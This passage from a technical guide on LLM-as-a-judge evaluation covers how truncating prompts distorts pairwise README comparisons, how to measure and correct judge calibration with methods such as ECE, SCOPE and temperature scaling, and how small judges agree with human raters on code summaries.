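A program must cut prompts that exceed the judge's context window, but many programs set a lower limit. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (Pall, 2026) lists a window of 8,192 tokens for LLaMA-3-8B and 32,768 for Mistral-7B. A GPU has to store intermediate results for every token of the prompt. For Mistral-7B, these take about 0.13 megabytes per token in a 16-bit format, so a full window needs about 4.3 gigabytes on top of the weights. Pall's GPU had 8 gigabytes of memory in total.

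Written reasoning also takes up space in the context. In Subramanian's tests, Qwen3.5-4B used a median of 3,319 tokens before its verdict, which would leave 777 tokens for the prompt under a 4,096-token limit. Cost is a weaker reason to cut documents, since at the prices given earlier, shortening prompts from 6,000 to 4,096 tokens would save less than $4 on ten thousand judgments with the hosted Qwen 3 8B.

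### Where the cut falls

Suppose the limit is 4,096 tokens. The prompt has 300 tokens of instructions, then 1,500 of source code, then two READMEs of 2,400 and 1,800 tokens. That makes 6,000 tokens, ignoring the few at the end that open the judge's answer, so the program has to remove 1,904.

The simplest method cuts the end of the whole prompt. The instructions and code take 1,800 tokens, which leaves 2,296 for the documents. If the longer README comes first, it fills this space and the other is cut entirely. If the shorter one comes first, all of it fits, along with the first 496 tokens of the longer one.

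Cutting the start of the prompt removes all the instructions and code, plus the first 104 tokens of whichever README comes first. The judge still receives nearly all of both READMEs, but not the question it is supposed to answer about them.

The program can also give each document its own budget. Splitting the 2,296 tokens equally gives each README 1,148, which is 48% of the longer one and 64% of the shorter. Keeping the same share of each, about 55%, leaves 1,312 tokens of the longer and 984 of the shorter.

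| Method | Longer README (2,400) | Shorter README (1,800) | Instructions and code (1,800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the end, longer first | 2,296 | 0 | 1,800 |
| Cut the end, shorter first | 496 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Cut the start, longer first | 2,296 | 1,800 | 0 |
| Cut the start, shorter first | 2,400 | 1,696 | 0 |
| Equal budgets | 1,148 | 1,148 | 1,800 |
| Equal shares | 1,312 | 984 | 1,800 |

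Cutting both documents to the same length removes more of the longer one, but keeping the same fraction of each gives the judge more text from the system that wrote the longer document. Cutting to the same length seems easier to defend, because the judge then receives the same amount of text from both systems.

A fourth method selects passages, such as the installation section of each README or the beginning and end of each document. Selecting by heading lets the judge compare corresponding sections, but it returns nothing if an author used an unusual heading.

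Cutting the end of a finished prompt is also risky for a two-logit judge because it removes the tokens that open the judge's answer. The last position then falls in the middle of a README, and the logits for "A" and "B" only reflect how that README might continue, but the softmax over them still returns a plausible number. The program should therefore shorten the documents before building the prompt around them.

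### Why judging both orders does not repair the cut

Averaging the scores from both orders cancels the judge's bias towards one position in the prompt only if the judge compares the same two texts each time. Cutting the end of the prompt changes the texts between orders, because it shortens whichever document comes second.

Suppose the judge would slightly prefer the shorter README if it saw both in full, so the preference q for the longer one is −0.5. Its lean b towards the first place is 0.9. With the longer README first, the judge compares 2,296 tokens with nothing, which might raise q to 4. With the shorter README first, it compares a complete document with a 496-token fragment of the longer one, which might lower q to −2. The two logit differences for the longer README are

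$$d_{\text{first}} = 4 + 0.9 = 4.9 \qquad\qquad d_{\text{second}} = -2 - 0.9 = -2.9$$

The two runs average 1.0, which gives the longer README a preference probability of 0.73, although the judge prefers the other one. Averaging cancels the position bias, so the whole error comes from the cut. Half the difference between the two runs is 3.9, so the cut also makes the position bias look four times as strong as it is. If a win counted only when the same text won in both orders, this pair would be a tie.

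If verdicts reverse much more often for long pairs than for short ones, the first thing to check is whether the program cuts off the end of the prompt.

### What a fair cut hides

When both documents are cut to the same number of tokens, the judge compares only their openings. A README usually opens by describing the project and perhaps how to install it, while configuration, troubleshooting and the licence tend to come later. Many model cards also put the model's limitations near the end. An error after the cut, such as a wrong command at token 1,500 of a README, would not affect the verdict.

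Omissions are just as hard to judge, because a README that never explains configuration looks the same as one that explains it after the cut. In the README study by Saleh and colleagues, the team of agents covered more of the recommended sections than the single prompt did. If the additional sections came late in the document, cutting both READMEs equally would hide much of what the extra tokens had added.

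The cut can also make a document look worse than it is, for example by ending it in the middle of a command. Cutting at the end of a section avoids this, and a short marker such as "[text removed]" shows that the document continues.

### How often cutting changes the verdict

*Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges could predict which of two code completions, chat answers or code edits a developer had preferred. Six of the judges had limits of 2,048 to 4,096 tokens. The table compares their accuracy on prompts within the limit and on prompts that the program had to cut.

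| Judge | Completion, full → cut | Chat, full → cut | Edits, full → cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atla Selene Mini (8B) | 42.2% → 19.0% | 29.7% → 16.3% | 36.2% → 25.7% |
| Atla Selene (70B) | 47.3% → 18.2% | 33.3% → 22.1% | 36.6% → 34.6% |
| Prometheus 2 (7B) | 33.5% → 21.3% | 37.0% → 24.0% | 28.3% → 23.8% |
| Skywork Critic (70B) | 49.4% → 31.8% | 52.1% → 51.1% | 33.8% → 25.2% |
| PairRM (0.4B) | 53.8% → 48.5% | 52.6% → 50.7% | 50.0% → 45.8% |
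| GRM-Gemma (2B) | 54.6% → 100.0% | 46.2% → 53.8% | 47.2% → 42.9% |

Accuracy is lower on the cut prompts in 16 of the 18 comparisons. Many figures for the first four judges are far below chance (50%), apparently because verdicts that changed with the order count as wrong. Cutting the end of a prompt would produce more of these reversals.

These figures can't show how much of the loss came from the cut, because the two columns contain different examples and long prompts may be harder to judge even in full. The 100% for GRM-Gemma may not reflect good judgment. The developer's choice was always the second text in the completion data, so if the cut removed both completions and left two identical inputs, a fixed tie-breaking rule would score either 0% or 100%.

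Judging the same items with and without the cut is a better test. Pall did this after finding an undisclosed cut in the study's own program. A small model, phi4-mini, judged answers to questions about Indian financial regulation against a reference. The program had limited the question to 600 characters, the reference to 300 and the answer to 500. Pall removed these limits and reran the judge on the 449 rows where the answer or reference had been shortened. The verdict changed in 52 of them (about 12%), with 19 answers newly marked right and 33 newly marked wrong.

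The program had already cut the models' answers when it saved them, keeping only the first 200 to 500 characters. Of the 4,128 answers the judge marked, 554 were exactly at their limit. Even a judge with an unlimited context window could not have recovered the missing text. Saved READMEs can be cut in the same way, and many files of exactly the same length can be a sign of this.

Removing the cut changed much less in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026). GPT-4.1-mini read transcripts of AI agents handling airline and retail customers and judged whether each agent had succeeded. The program kept 600 characters of each tool result and removed the middle of any transcript longer than 12,000 characters. Of the 120 transcripts that people had also labelled, 57 exceeded that limit. With the full text, 8 of the 120 verdicts changed, compared with 5 for a version of the judge that also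 received the company's policy. Agreement with the human labels on whether the agent had handled the task correctly rose from 58% to 60%, which was not statistically significant.

One reason may be that this judge made little use of the evidence. A rule that passed every transcript would have agreed with people 57% of the time. In 11 transcripts the agent had changed a customer's data when it should not have, and the judge passed all 11 when it read the shortened text and 10 when it read the full text. Cutting can't make a judge much worse at catching errors it already misses in the full text, so the result doesn't show that cutting is harmless for a better judge.

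In the same study, a second model checked each change to the data before the agent made it, but it received only the first 800 characters of each message. In one retail conversation, this cut led the checker to reject a legitimate change five times. The order's status appeared at character 950 of a 1,304-character tool result, and the checker's output repeatedly stated that nothing in the conversation confirmed it. A README judge might likewise treat an installation section as missing if it falls after the cut. The limit truncated about 59% of tool results in the retail conversations and 28% in the airline ones.

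### What the judge needs to see

Removing the 1,500 tokens of source code would make room for almost all of both READMEs, but the judge could no longer check them against the code. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, measured how much accuracy judges lose without the source. They asked three large commercial judges whether a document supported each of 1,100 claims, and scored them by balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on supported and unsupported claims. Guessing would score 0.5. The judges scored 0.565 to 0.587 when they saw only the claim and 0.775 to 0.795 when they also saw the document. Without the document, the most expensive judge was hardly better than the cheapest, though it cost 10 to 17 times as much.

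One of their examples shows why. A system had to use three passages to answer a question about the cost of adding a second floor to a house. It replied that the passages did not allow an estimate. In three runs, a judge that saw only this careful answer found nothing wrong with it. When the judge also saw the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a price per square foot.

The judge may need only a small part of the source. In a test with 166 answers, Kumar and colleagues showed Gemini 2.5 Flash only the three source sentences closest to each claim, which made up 11% of the source. The judge found 90.8% of the marked errors, compared with 92.7% when it had the whole source. But it also raised more false alarms, 3.73 per correct answer instead of 3.36, and so missed the target that the researchers had set in advance. Removing those sentences and keeping the other 89% nearly tripled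 the false alarms. (These counts depend on a second model, which decided whether each complaint matched a marked error.)

If 11% of the code were enough in the README example, it would take 165 tokens instead of 1,500. That would leave 3,631 tokens for the documents, enough for the whole shorter README and 1,831 tokens of the longer one. The 11% figure probably won't carry over to code, where a single command can depend on several files. The program also has to select code for the claims in both READMEs, since code chosen for only one would leave the other's claims without support. Selecting code by claims can't reveal a feature that neither README mentions, so finding such omissions requires a separate list of the project's features.

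More context can also make a judge worse. When Kumar and colleagues replaced the right source with one from a different question, there were 20.9 false alarms per correct answer, up from 12.4 with no source. Mixing the right source with up to ten irrelevant documents did less harm, lowering the share of errors found by 2 to 5 percentage points.

Giving the judge a human-written reference along with the source raised balanced accuracy by about 0.05 on questions with a single right answer. On news summaries, adding a human summary to the article lowered balanced accuracy from 0.769 to 0.618, because the judge flagged correct sentences that the human summary did not cover. A README is more like a summary than a question with a single right answer, so if space is short, the original README seems a better candidate for removal than the relevant code.

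All these judges looked for errors in a single text. No one has tested whether a small two-logit judge choosing between two texts could make similar use of the source. Even the larger judge gained little from the source on summaries of long documents, where its balanced accuracy rose only from 0.689 to 0.700.

### Long documents that fit

A larger context window avoids cutting, but judges may still struggle with long texts. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) introduces LongJudgeBench to test this. Its texts include research reports, scientific surveys, stories and medical reviews, and they average about 9,250 tokens, compared with 194 for the answers in MT-Bench. Measured against expert labels, 32 combinations of model and prompt had an average accuracy of 56.4%, and the best reached 67.4%, while guessing between two texts would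 give 50%.

The smallest open-weight judge was Qwen3-32B, more than twice the size of the models considered here. With a plain prompt and its reasoning mode off, it was right 54.6% of the time. Turning reasoning on lowered this to 49.8%, although reasoning had helped small judges on short answers.

Length alone doesn't explain the low scores, and what the judge had to assess seems to matter at least as much. Chen and colleagues sorted each of their six datasets by length and compared four strong judges on the shortest and longest quarters. Accuracy tended to fall with length in three datasets. In a fourth it peaked in the second-shortest quarter, and some judges did better on the longer stories.

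One report of about 12,000 tokens covered a chemistry program at length but gave only a few sentences to the problem the user asked about. Qwen3-Max scored it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87. A README that describes every feature but barely explains installation could mislead a judge in the same way.

Some prompts were too long even for these models, especially when they also contained a reference and a scoring guide. Chen and colleagues counted these failures as wrong verdicts. This is stricter than dropping them, but the accuracy figure then combines length failures with errors of judgment, so a study should also report the number of failures.

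### What to report

Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Harness Self-Improvement*, state a clear rule for comparing whole code repositories. Their judges saw only the files that the task had asked for. The researchers kept the prompt to about 30–40% of the judge's maximum input, because long inputs can reduce a model's performance, and cut long files in the same way for both repositories. In one comparison that they print, GPT-5.5 wrote that the excerpts did not settle whether a financial model had used information from the future. A two-logit judge can't leave such a remark, so readers need other information about the cut:

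- the judge's context window and any lower limit in the program, in tokens of the judge's own tokenizer
- the order of the parts in the prompt, the budget for each, and which part the program shortens first
- whether the program cuts at the start, middle or end, and whether it leaves a marker
- how many pairs the cut affected, and how much text it removed from each system's documents
- any earlier limit on saving or generating the documents
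- what the program did with prompts that still didn't fit

The share of affected pairs shows how much the cut could have changed the result. If a program shortens documents in 60 of 180 pairs and this changes 12% of their verdicts, as in Pall's audit, about seven verdicts would change. If all of them favoured the same system, its win rate would rise by about four percentage points. This one-sided error is plausible when one system writes much longer READMEs than the other.

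A program can also prevent accidental cuts. Pall's corrected version sizes the context window to fit the longest prompt in the dataset, plus a 25% margin and room for the answer, and checks that every prompt fits. If some pairs still need cutting, the win rate on the uncut pairs is worth reporting, although those pairs have shorter documents and may not represent the rest. It is more informative to judge a sample of the cut pairs again in full, on a larger GPU if necessary, and report how many verdicts change.

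## Calibration and when to discard a judgment

Someone who compares two systems can keep the judge's confident verdicts and either discard the rest or have people judge those pairs instead. This only helps if the judge is right more often when its preference probability is further from 0.5, and checking that requires comparing its verdicts with human preferences.

### What a probability of 0.8 should mean

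A preference probability of 0.8 for a README is usable if readers prefer that README in about 80% of the pairs where the judge gives that probability. Researchers usually work with the judge's confidence, the larger of the two preference probabilities for a pair.

Whether a judge is calibrated depends on which readers it is compared with and what they are asked. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) uses PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection of chat answers in which each pair has one label for the safer answer and another for the more helpful one. When a judge reports 0.8, its choice may match one of these labels 80% of the time but match the other at a different rate. With READMEs, a newcomer may prefer one with a long installation guide, while a maintainer may prefer one that gets to the configuration options quickly.

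### Measuring calibration

The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts judgments into groups by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with the share of its verdicts that were right:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\left|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\right|$$

Here n is the number of judgments and n_m the number in group m. The table works through an invented example with 100 judgments.

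| Confidence | Judgments | Average confidence | Share right | Gap | Gap × share of judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 10 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 10 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 10 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.015 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 20 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.030 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 50 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.085 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.14. This judge is too confident in every group, so its ECE equals its average confidence, 0.85, minus its accuracy, 0.71.

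*Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) points out that ECE depends on how wide the groups are. In a wide group, overconfidence in some judgments can cancel underconfidence in others. Chance matters more in a small group. With ten judgments, the share of correct judgments has a standard error of up to 16 percentage points, so even a perfectly calibrated judge would show some error.

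Calibration is different from accuracy. A judge that is right 71% of the time and always reports 0.71 has an ECE of zero, but its confidence is useless for deciding which verdicts to discard. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about any predictor that always returns the overall average.

Discarding judgments by confidence relies on right verdicts having higher confidence than wrong ones. The AUROC (area under the ROC curve) measures this as the chance that a randomly chosen right verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. A value of 0.5 means that confidence does not help distinguish right verdicts from wrong ones, and 1 means that it separates them perfectly. The judge in the table scores about 0.63 if all judgments in the same group count as tied.

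### How well a two-logit judge is calibrated

Badshah and colleagues presented their method, SCOPE, at ICML 2026. They tested it with the two-logit readout, averaging the probabilities from both answer orders. The test used 2,000 pairs with a clear preferred answer from each of MT-Bench, RewardBench and Chatbot Arena. The judges were Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-70B. The table gives the results for the 7-billion-parameter model.

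| Qwen2.5-7B | Accuracy, one order → both | ECE, one order → both | AUROC, one order → both |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.731 → 0.738 | 0.239 → 0.143 | 0.658 → 0.685 |
| RewardBench | 0.757 → 0.807 | 0.210 → 0.104 | 0.727 → 0.744 |
| Chatbot Arena | 0.751 → 0.766 | 0.218 → 0.138 | 0.709 → 0.711 |

When judging each pair in only one order, the model was far too confident. On MT-Bench, 91% of its verdicts passed a cut-off of 0.9, and 25% of those were wrong. That is two and a half times the maximum error rate a user would expect if they read 0.9 as "at most 10% errors".

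Averaging the judge's probabilities over both orders reduces the overconfidence, because a verdict that depends only on position ends up near 0.5. The expected calibration error (ECE) on MT-Bench fell by 40% to 0.143, while accuracy hardly changed. That error is still large, so an averaged probability of 0.8 from this judge doesn't reliably mean an 80% chance of being right.

A bigger judge isn't necessarily better calibrated. On MT-Bench, when each pair was judged in both orders, Qwen2.5-14B was more accurate than the 7B model (0.766) but had a higher ECE (0.174). Its AUROC was also much higher, at 0.777, which makes it the better choice for discarding doubtful verdicts. By contrast, the confidence that Qwen2.5-7B stated in words had an ECE of 0.146, nearly as low as that of the two-order probability, but didn't separate right verdicts from wrong ones.

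An appendix to *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) reports similar overconfidence in token probabilities on 490 pairs of chat answers, but doesn't name the judge. Where the probability for A was above 0.8, it averaged 0.98, but A won only 61% of the time. Asking the judge to write down the probability that A was better reduced the average gap between probability and win rate across the groups from 0.27 to 0.12. This seems to conflict with the result for Qwen2.5-7B, but Landesberg asked only for a probability, whereas Badshah and colleagues asked for a verdict and a confidence score together. It would be worth trying both on a sample before relying on either.

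The share of votes among several sampled verdicts was a poor measure of confidence. With five samples at a temperature of 0.7, the winner's share had an AUROC of only 0.413 for Qwen2.5-7B on MT-Bench. However, the majority verdict was right 84.3% of the time, about ten percentage points more than the two-order method. That gain is hard to explain if each sample was a single letter, because the majority should then tend towards the letter with the higher logit.

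### Choosing which judgments to keep

SCOPE measures doubt with the entropy of the averaged probability p:

$$s = -\left[p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)\right]$$

The entropy is highest, 0.693, when p is 0.5, and it falls to zero as p approaches 0 or 1. In the running example, the average probability of 0.561 for README 1 gives an entropy of 0.686, so the judgment is almost as uncertain as possible. A probability of 0.8 gives an entropy of 0.50, and 0.95 gives 0.20. Because entropy falls as confidence rises, keeping judgments with an entropy of at most 0.50 is the same as keeping those with a confidence of at least 0.8.

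The method finds the cut-off from labelled pairs:

1. Collect pairs for which people have chosen the better text.
2. Run the judge on each pair in both orders, and record its verdict and entropy.
3. Sort the pairs from the lowest entropy to the highest.
4. Choose an error limit α, such as 0.10.
5. For every possible cut-off, add 1 − α for each wrong verdict it would keep and subtract α for each right one.
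6. Among the cut-offs with a total of −1 or lower, use the one that keeps the most pairs. If there are none, discard everything.

With k verdicts kept and w of them wrong, the condition in the last step simplifies to

$$\frac{w+1}{k} \le \alpha$$

The rule therefore counts one more error than the labels show. The next table applies it to 200 invented labelled pairs with a limit of 10%.

| Pairs kept | Wrong | (Wrong + 1) / kept | Within 10%? |
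|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 0.150 | No |
| 60 | 4 | 0.083 | Yes |
| 100 | 9 | 0.100 | Yes |
| 120 | 12 | 0.108 | No |
| 200 | 52 | 0.265 | No |

If these were the only cut-offs, the rule would choose the one that keeps 100 pairs. The smallest set contains the most confident verdicts but fails because two errors are a large share of 20 pairs. The program therefore has to check every cut-off instead of stopping at the first failure.

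Badshah and colleagues set the cut-off on a random half of each collection and tested it on the other half, 1,000 times. This is the share of pairs each judge kept at a 10% limit:

| Judge | MT-Bench | RewardBench | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 25% | 59% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50% | 89% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 50% | 98% | 55% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 54% | 94% | 58% |

The average error among the kept verdicts was between 9.7% and 9.9% in every case. If the 7B judge did as well on the README study's 180 repositories as on MT-Bench, it would keep about 44 pairs and misjudge four of them. On MT-Bench, the judge kept 2% of pairs at an error limit of 5%, 56% at 15% and 80% at 20%. On JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct, it kept only 2% at a limit of 10%. Checking facts in a README may be closer to JudgeBench than to ordinary chat.

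The kept pairs aren't a random sample, so a win rate computed from them describes only the pairs on which the judge was confident. The collections left out ties, so the figures don't show how often the judge is confident about two texts that people consider equally good. Such pairs could be common when two systems write similar READMEs.

### How far the guarantee reaches

SCOPE proves that the error rate among kept verdicts will be at most α if the labelled and new pairs are exchangeable, as they would be if a single pool had been split into the two groups at random. The −1 in the rule allows for the new pair, which can add at most 1 − α to the total.

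The proof has a gap, however. It assumes a new pair is no more likely to be wrong than the labelled ones, but the rule chose its cut-off because the labelled pairs within it had few errors. If a judge is wrong 12% of the time and its confidence is unrelated to its errors, 12% of the new verdicts the rule keeps will be wrong on average, whatever the cut-off, so it should keep none. Yet the ten most confident labelled verdicts will all be right by luck 28% of the time, and the rule will then accept a cut-off. The problem did little harm in the experiments, where confidence helped predict errors and there were 1,000 labelled pairs.

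Even where the limit holds, it applies to the average error over many labelled sets, and a user has only one set. For Skywork-Critic-8B, a model trained to compare answers, the error on MT-Bench averaged 9.8% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so a user could easily get 12%.

A stricter rule requires high confidence that the true error rate is within the limit. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) uses the Clopper–Pearson bound, the highest error rate that is still plausible after w errors in k verdicts. With 95% confidence and a 10% limit, it allows four errors among 100 kept verdicts, where SCOPE allows nine. The bound is exact for a cut-off fixed in advance, but searching many cut-offs for the best one weakens it, so the paper also reports a version corrected for the search.

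The judges in that study, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, decided whether single factual answers were true. When a judge's confidence was too low, the program searched the web and ran the judge again with the results in the prompt. It discarded the judgment only if confidence was still too low. With the error limit set at 20%, Qwen3-14B needed no search for about 45% of one set of questions. A README judge could work similarly, with the source code added only for low-confidence pairs. That would use less context, but the second round would need its own confidence cut-off.

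A cut-off set on one kind of text can fail on another. When Qwen2.5-7B's cut-off was set on RewardBench and applied to MT-Bench, 15.7% of the remaining verdicts were wrong, against a target of 10%. The 32B judge's RewardBench cut-off led to 20.3% errors on Chatbot Arena. The 7B judge's MT-Bench cut-off was too strict for RewardBench, where it kept 35% of pairs instead of 59%, and 4.9% of the verdicts were wrong. We can't know beforehand whether READMEs are easier or harder to judge than chat answers, so a cut-off from a chat benchmark can't guarantee an error rate on READMEs.

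### Correcting the probabilities

Temperature scaling divides every logit difference by one number, which the user fits on human-labelled pairs. This number is separate from the temperature used for sampling, which is not fitted to labels. Suppose a judge is right 73% of the time when its logit difference is 3. The option softmax gives a probability of 0.95 for that difference. If the difference is first divided by 3, the softmax gives 0.73, which matches the judge's accuracy.

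Fitting a single temperature can be enough to calibrate a judge. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) took the gap between a judge's scores for two answers, averaged it over both presentation orders, and fitted a separate temperature for each judge and collection. GPT-OSS-120B's ECE was at most 0.07 on all three collections. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports nearly perfect calibration with a temperature of 1.75, but its judge was a small classifier trained to compare answers with a reference, and it was reasonably calibrated before scaling.

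Temperature scaling divides the logits by a positive number, which never changes the winner, as *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* notes. If the program applies it to the order-averaged logit difference, it also doesn't change which pairs the judge is most confident about, so SCOPE would keep the same pairs. Scaling therefore makes the probabilities easier to interpret but doesn't help find errors. It also can't fix cases where a higher probability goes with a lower win rate. In Landesberg's data, A won 57% of the pairs where its predicted probability of winning was around 0.31, but only 36% of those where it was around 0.69. Few pairs fell in that middle range, so this may be chance.

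A linear probe can use more information than two logits. Radharapu and colleagues had the judges write out their reasoning and a statement of their uncertainty. They then fitted a linear probe to predict whether the verdict was right from the judge's internal activations at the last token, which are the numbers it uses to compute its next output. The probe was fitted to minimise the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong).

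| Llama 8B as the judge | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, majority of ten samples | ECE, probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human preferences (PPE) | 0.166 | 0.143 | 0.093 |
| JudgeBench | 0.188 | 0.171 | 0.119 |
| RewardBench | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.145 |

Radharapu and colleagues trained the probe on PPE, a collection of about 23,000 pairs, and it generalized to JudgeBench. On RewardBench it did much worse than stated confidence. The researchers explain that the judges are usually right on RewardBench, so their overconfidence happens to match the results, while the probe's lower estimates are too low. A two-logit judge produces the same kind of activations in its single forward pass, so a probe would add almost no computation, but the researchers didn't test one on a judge that answers immediately.

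### Calibration within groups

A judge can be well calibrated overall and still favour one system. Suppose its verdicts with a confidence of 0.8 are right 70% of the time when it picks the longer README and 90% of the time when it picks the shorter one. If the two cases are equally common, the average is 80%, and the ECE doesn't reveal the bias. If one system always writes the longer README, its wins will be less reliable than the other system's at the same confidence.

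CaLLM, the method in *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge*, corrects the judge's confidence within many groups of text pairs at once. It combines the judge's stated confidence with a numerical summary of how the two texts differ, and learns from labelled pairs where the confidence is too high or too low. The user can also supply groups, such as pairs in which the first text is longer.

The gain depends on the amount of data. With Muse-Glimmer-30B as the judge, the calibration error related to length fell from 22.5% to 5.6% on PKU-SafeRLHF, which has about 74,000 pairs, and to 2.8% when the method also received the length groups. On 709 pairs from MT-Bench, it fell only from 16.2% to 13.5%, and to 12.3% with the groups. These percentages measure the largest accumulated error within a group, so they aren't comparable with ECE. A team with a few hundred labelled READMEs can expect a result closer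 to the one on MT-Bench.

Unlike temperature scaling, CaLLM can change the winner. It raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 58% to 61% on about 54,000 pairs from Chatbot Arena. But the corrected judge has partly learned the labellers' preferences, so if they chose longer READMEs because those looked more thorough, it will favour length too.

### When calibrated judges fail

*SLMEval* (Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues, 2025) tested several judges on two open-ended tasks from a to-do list app: writing a morning pep talk and recommending how to organise tasks. The paper uses "calibrated" differently, for methods that adjust a judge's scores to bring its ranking of models closer to people's. The table shows rank correlations with the preferences of 360 human annotators.

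| Method | Pep talks | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| G-Eval with written reasoning | 0.41 | −0.55 |
| G-Eval, also weighting scores by their probabilities | 0.19 | −0.53 |
| GPT-4 with position correction | −0.08 | −0.48 |
| SLMEval | 0.48 | 0.57 |

Weighting by probabilities and correcting for position closely resemble the techniques in a two-logit judge, and neither produced agreement with people on these tasks. The exact correlations are uncertain because the study ranked only about eleven models, and with so few, a correlation of −0.5 can arise by chance. SLMEval also weights each model using human comparisons of those same models, so some of its agreement with people comes from that data rather than from its judge, a compressed Llama 3.1.

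The study didn't measure whether verdicts given a probability of 0.8 were right 80% of the time. It matters for READMEs because a method that does well on standard benchmarks can still fail on a specific writing task, and the failure shows only when people judge that task.

### Labelling documentation pairs

Calibrating a README judge requires labelled pairs of READMEs from the two systems being compared, for repositories drawn at random from those the judge will assess. Choosing pairs with an obvious winner would make the cut-off too lenient. The judge also needs to score the labelled pairs with the same prompt, truncation and number format as in the main run. Changing the judge or either system requires new labels.

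SCOPE needs fewer labels than the other methods. With 50 labelled pairs and a 10% error limit, Qwen2.5-7B kept 19% of MT-Bench pairs, rising to 23% with 200 labelled pairs and 25% with 1,000. On Chatbot Arena, it kept 26%, 38% and 43%. About 200 labelled pairs therefore seems a sensible target. If the judge keeps 50 of those 200, SCOPE allows four errors among the 50, while the Clopper–Pearson bound allows one.

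The labels have to be reliable as well. When Badshah and colleagues flipped 5% of the MT-Bench labels at random, the share of pairs that the 7B judge kept fell from 25% to 6%, and at 10% it fell to 1.5%. This happens because the rule counts a wrong label as an error by the judge and becomes stricter. MT-Bench experts agree with each other 81% of the time, as they would if each mislabelled about 11% of pairs at random. A majority vote of three such readers would mislabel about 3%, so three labels per pair may be worth the extra work. Voting doesn't correct a bias that the readers share. If the readers and the judge all favour READMEs with many emojis, the judge will look more accurate than it is.

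Readers should also be able to call a pair equal. SCOPE does not handle ties, but a cautious way to include them would be to count every confident verdict on a tied pair as an error.

Pairs from the same repository are not independent evidence. The CaLLM study kept all comparisons with the same prompt on the same side of its data split. Badshah and colleagues split their data at random, and since MT-Bench has only 80 questions, the same questions must have appeared on both sides. A cut-off could perform worse on unfamiliar repositories, so it is safer to test it on repositories that were not used to set it.

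To check for a length effect, a user could label 100 pairs in which the judge picked the longer README and 100 in which it picked the shorter one. An accuracy of 80% would have a standard error of four percentage points in each group, which is small enough to detect the gap between 70% and 90% in the example above but not a gap of five points. For a single comparison on 180 repositories, labelling 200 pairs would take more work than having people judge every pair once. The labels are worth collecting when the same judge, prompt and systems will produce thousands of further comparisons.

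## What small judges reward in documentation, and whether people agree

Good documentation is true to the software, covers what readers need, lets them find it quickly and helps them finish their task. A judge that reads only two READMEs can check some of this but not all:

| Quality | What the two texts reveal | What they don't reveal |
|---|---|---|
| True | Contradictions within a README or between the two | Whether the installation command works |
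| Complete | A topic that only one README covers | A feature that neither README mentions |
| Findable | Headings, order and length | Whether readers look in the right place |
| Usable | Clear steps and examples | Whether a newcomer who follows the steps succeeds |

Suppose one README says the program needs Python 3.9 and the other says 3.11. The judge can detect that at least one is wrong, but not which one. It has far better evidence about organisation and style, so it may choose the README that looks more thorough. Human readers who don't run the software can make the same mistake, so agreement with people doesn't prove accuracy.

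### Code summaries

Crupi, Tufano and colleagues compared model judges of several sizes with human raters in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025). They collected 1,163 summaries of 198 long Java and Python functions, some written by the original developers and the rest by five language models. Nine people with at least a master's degree in computing rated the summaries from 1 to 5 on content adequacy (how much of the code's important information the summary contains), conciseness, and fluency. Three of them rated each summary.

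The judges received the code and one summary at a time, and wrote out their scores with reasons. The table shows their agreement with the median human score on the Java summaries, measured by Krippendorff's alpha. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less agreement than chance.

| Judge | Content adequacy | Conciseness | Fluency |
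|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | −0.04 | −0.64 | 0.04 |
| CodeLlama 13B | −0.02 | −0.68 | 0.16 |
| CodeLlama 34B | −0.11 | −0.40 | −0.02 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.18 | −0.23 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Human raters with each other | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.62 |

Only GPT-4-turbo agreed with people on all three qualities. The study also tried DeepSeek Coder models with 1.3, 6.7 and 33 billion parameters, but they failed to score more than half of the summaries, so the smallest judge with an agreement figure is CodeLlama 7B. A two-logit readout would have produced a score for every summary, though those scores might have been meaningless.

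The two smaller CodeLlama models gave almost every summary a 4 for content, so their scores are little help in choosing between two summaries. The 7B model's average scores for the six sources of summaries ranged only from 3.96 to 4.02, while the human averages ranged from 2.88 to 4.68.

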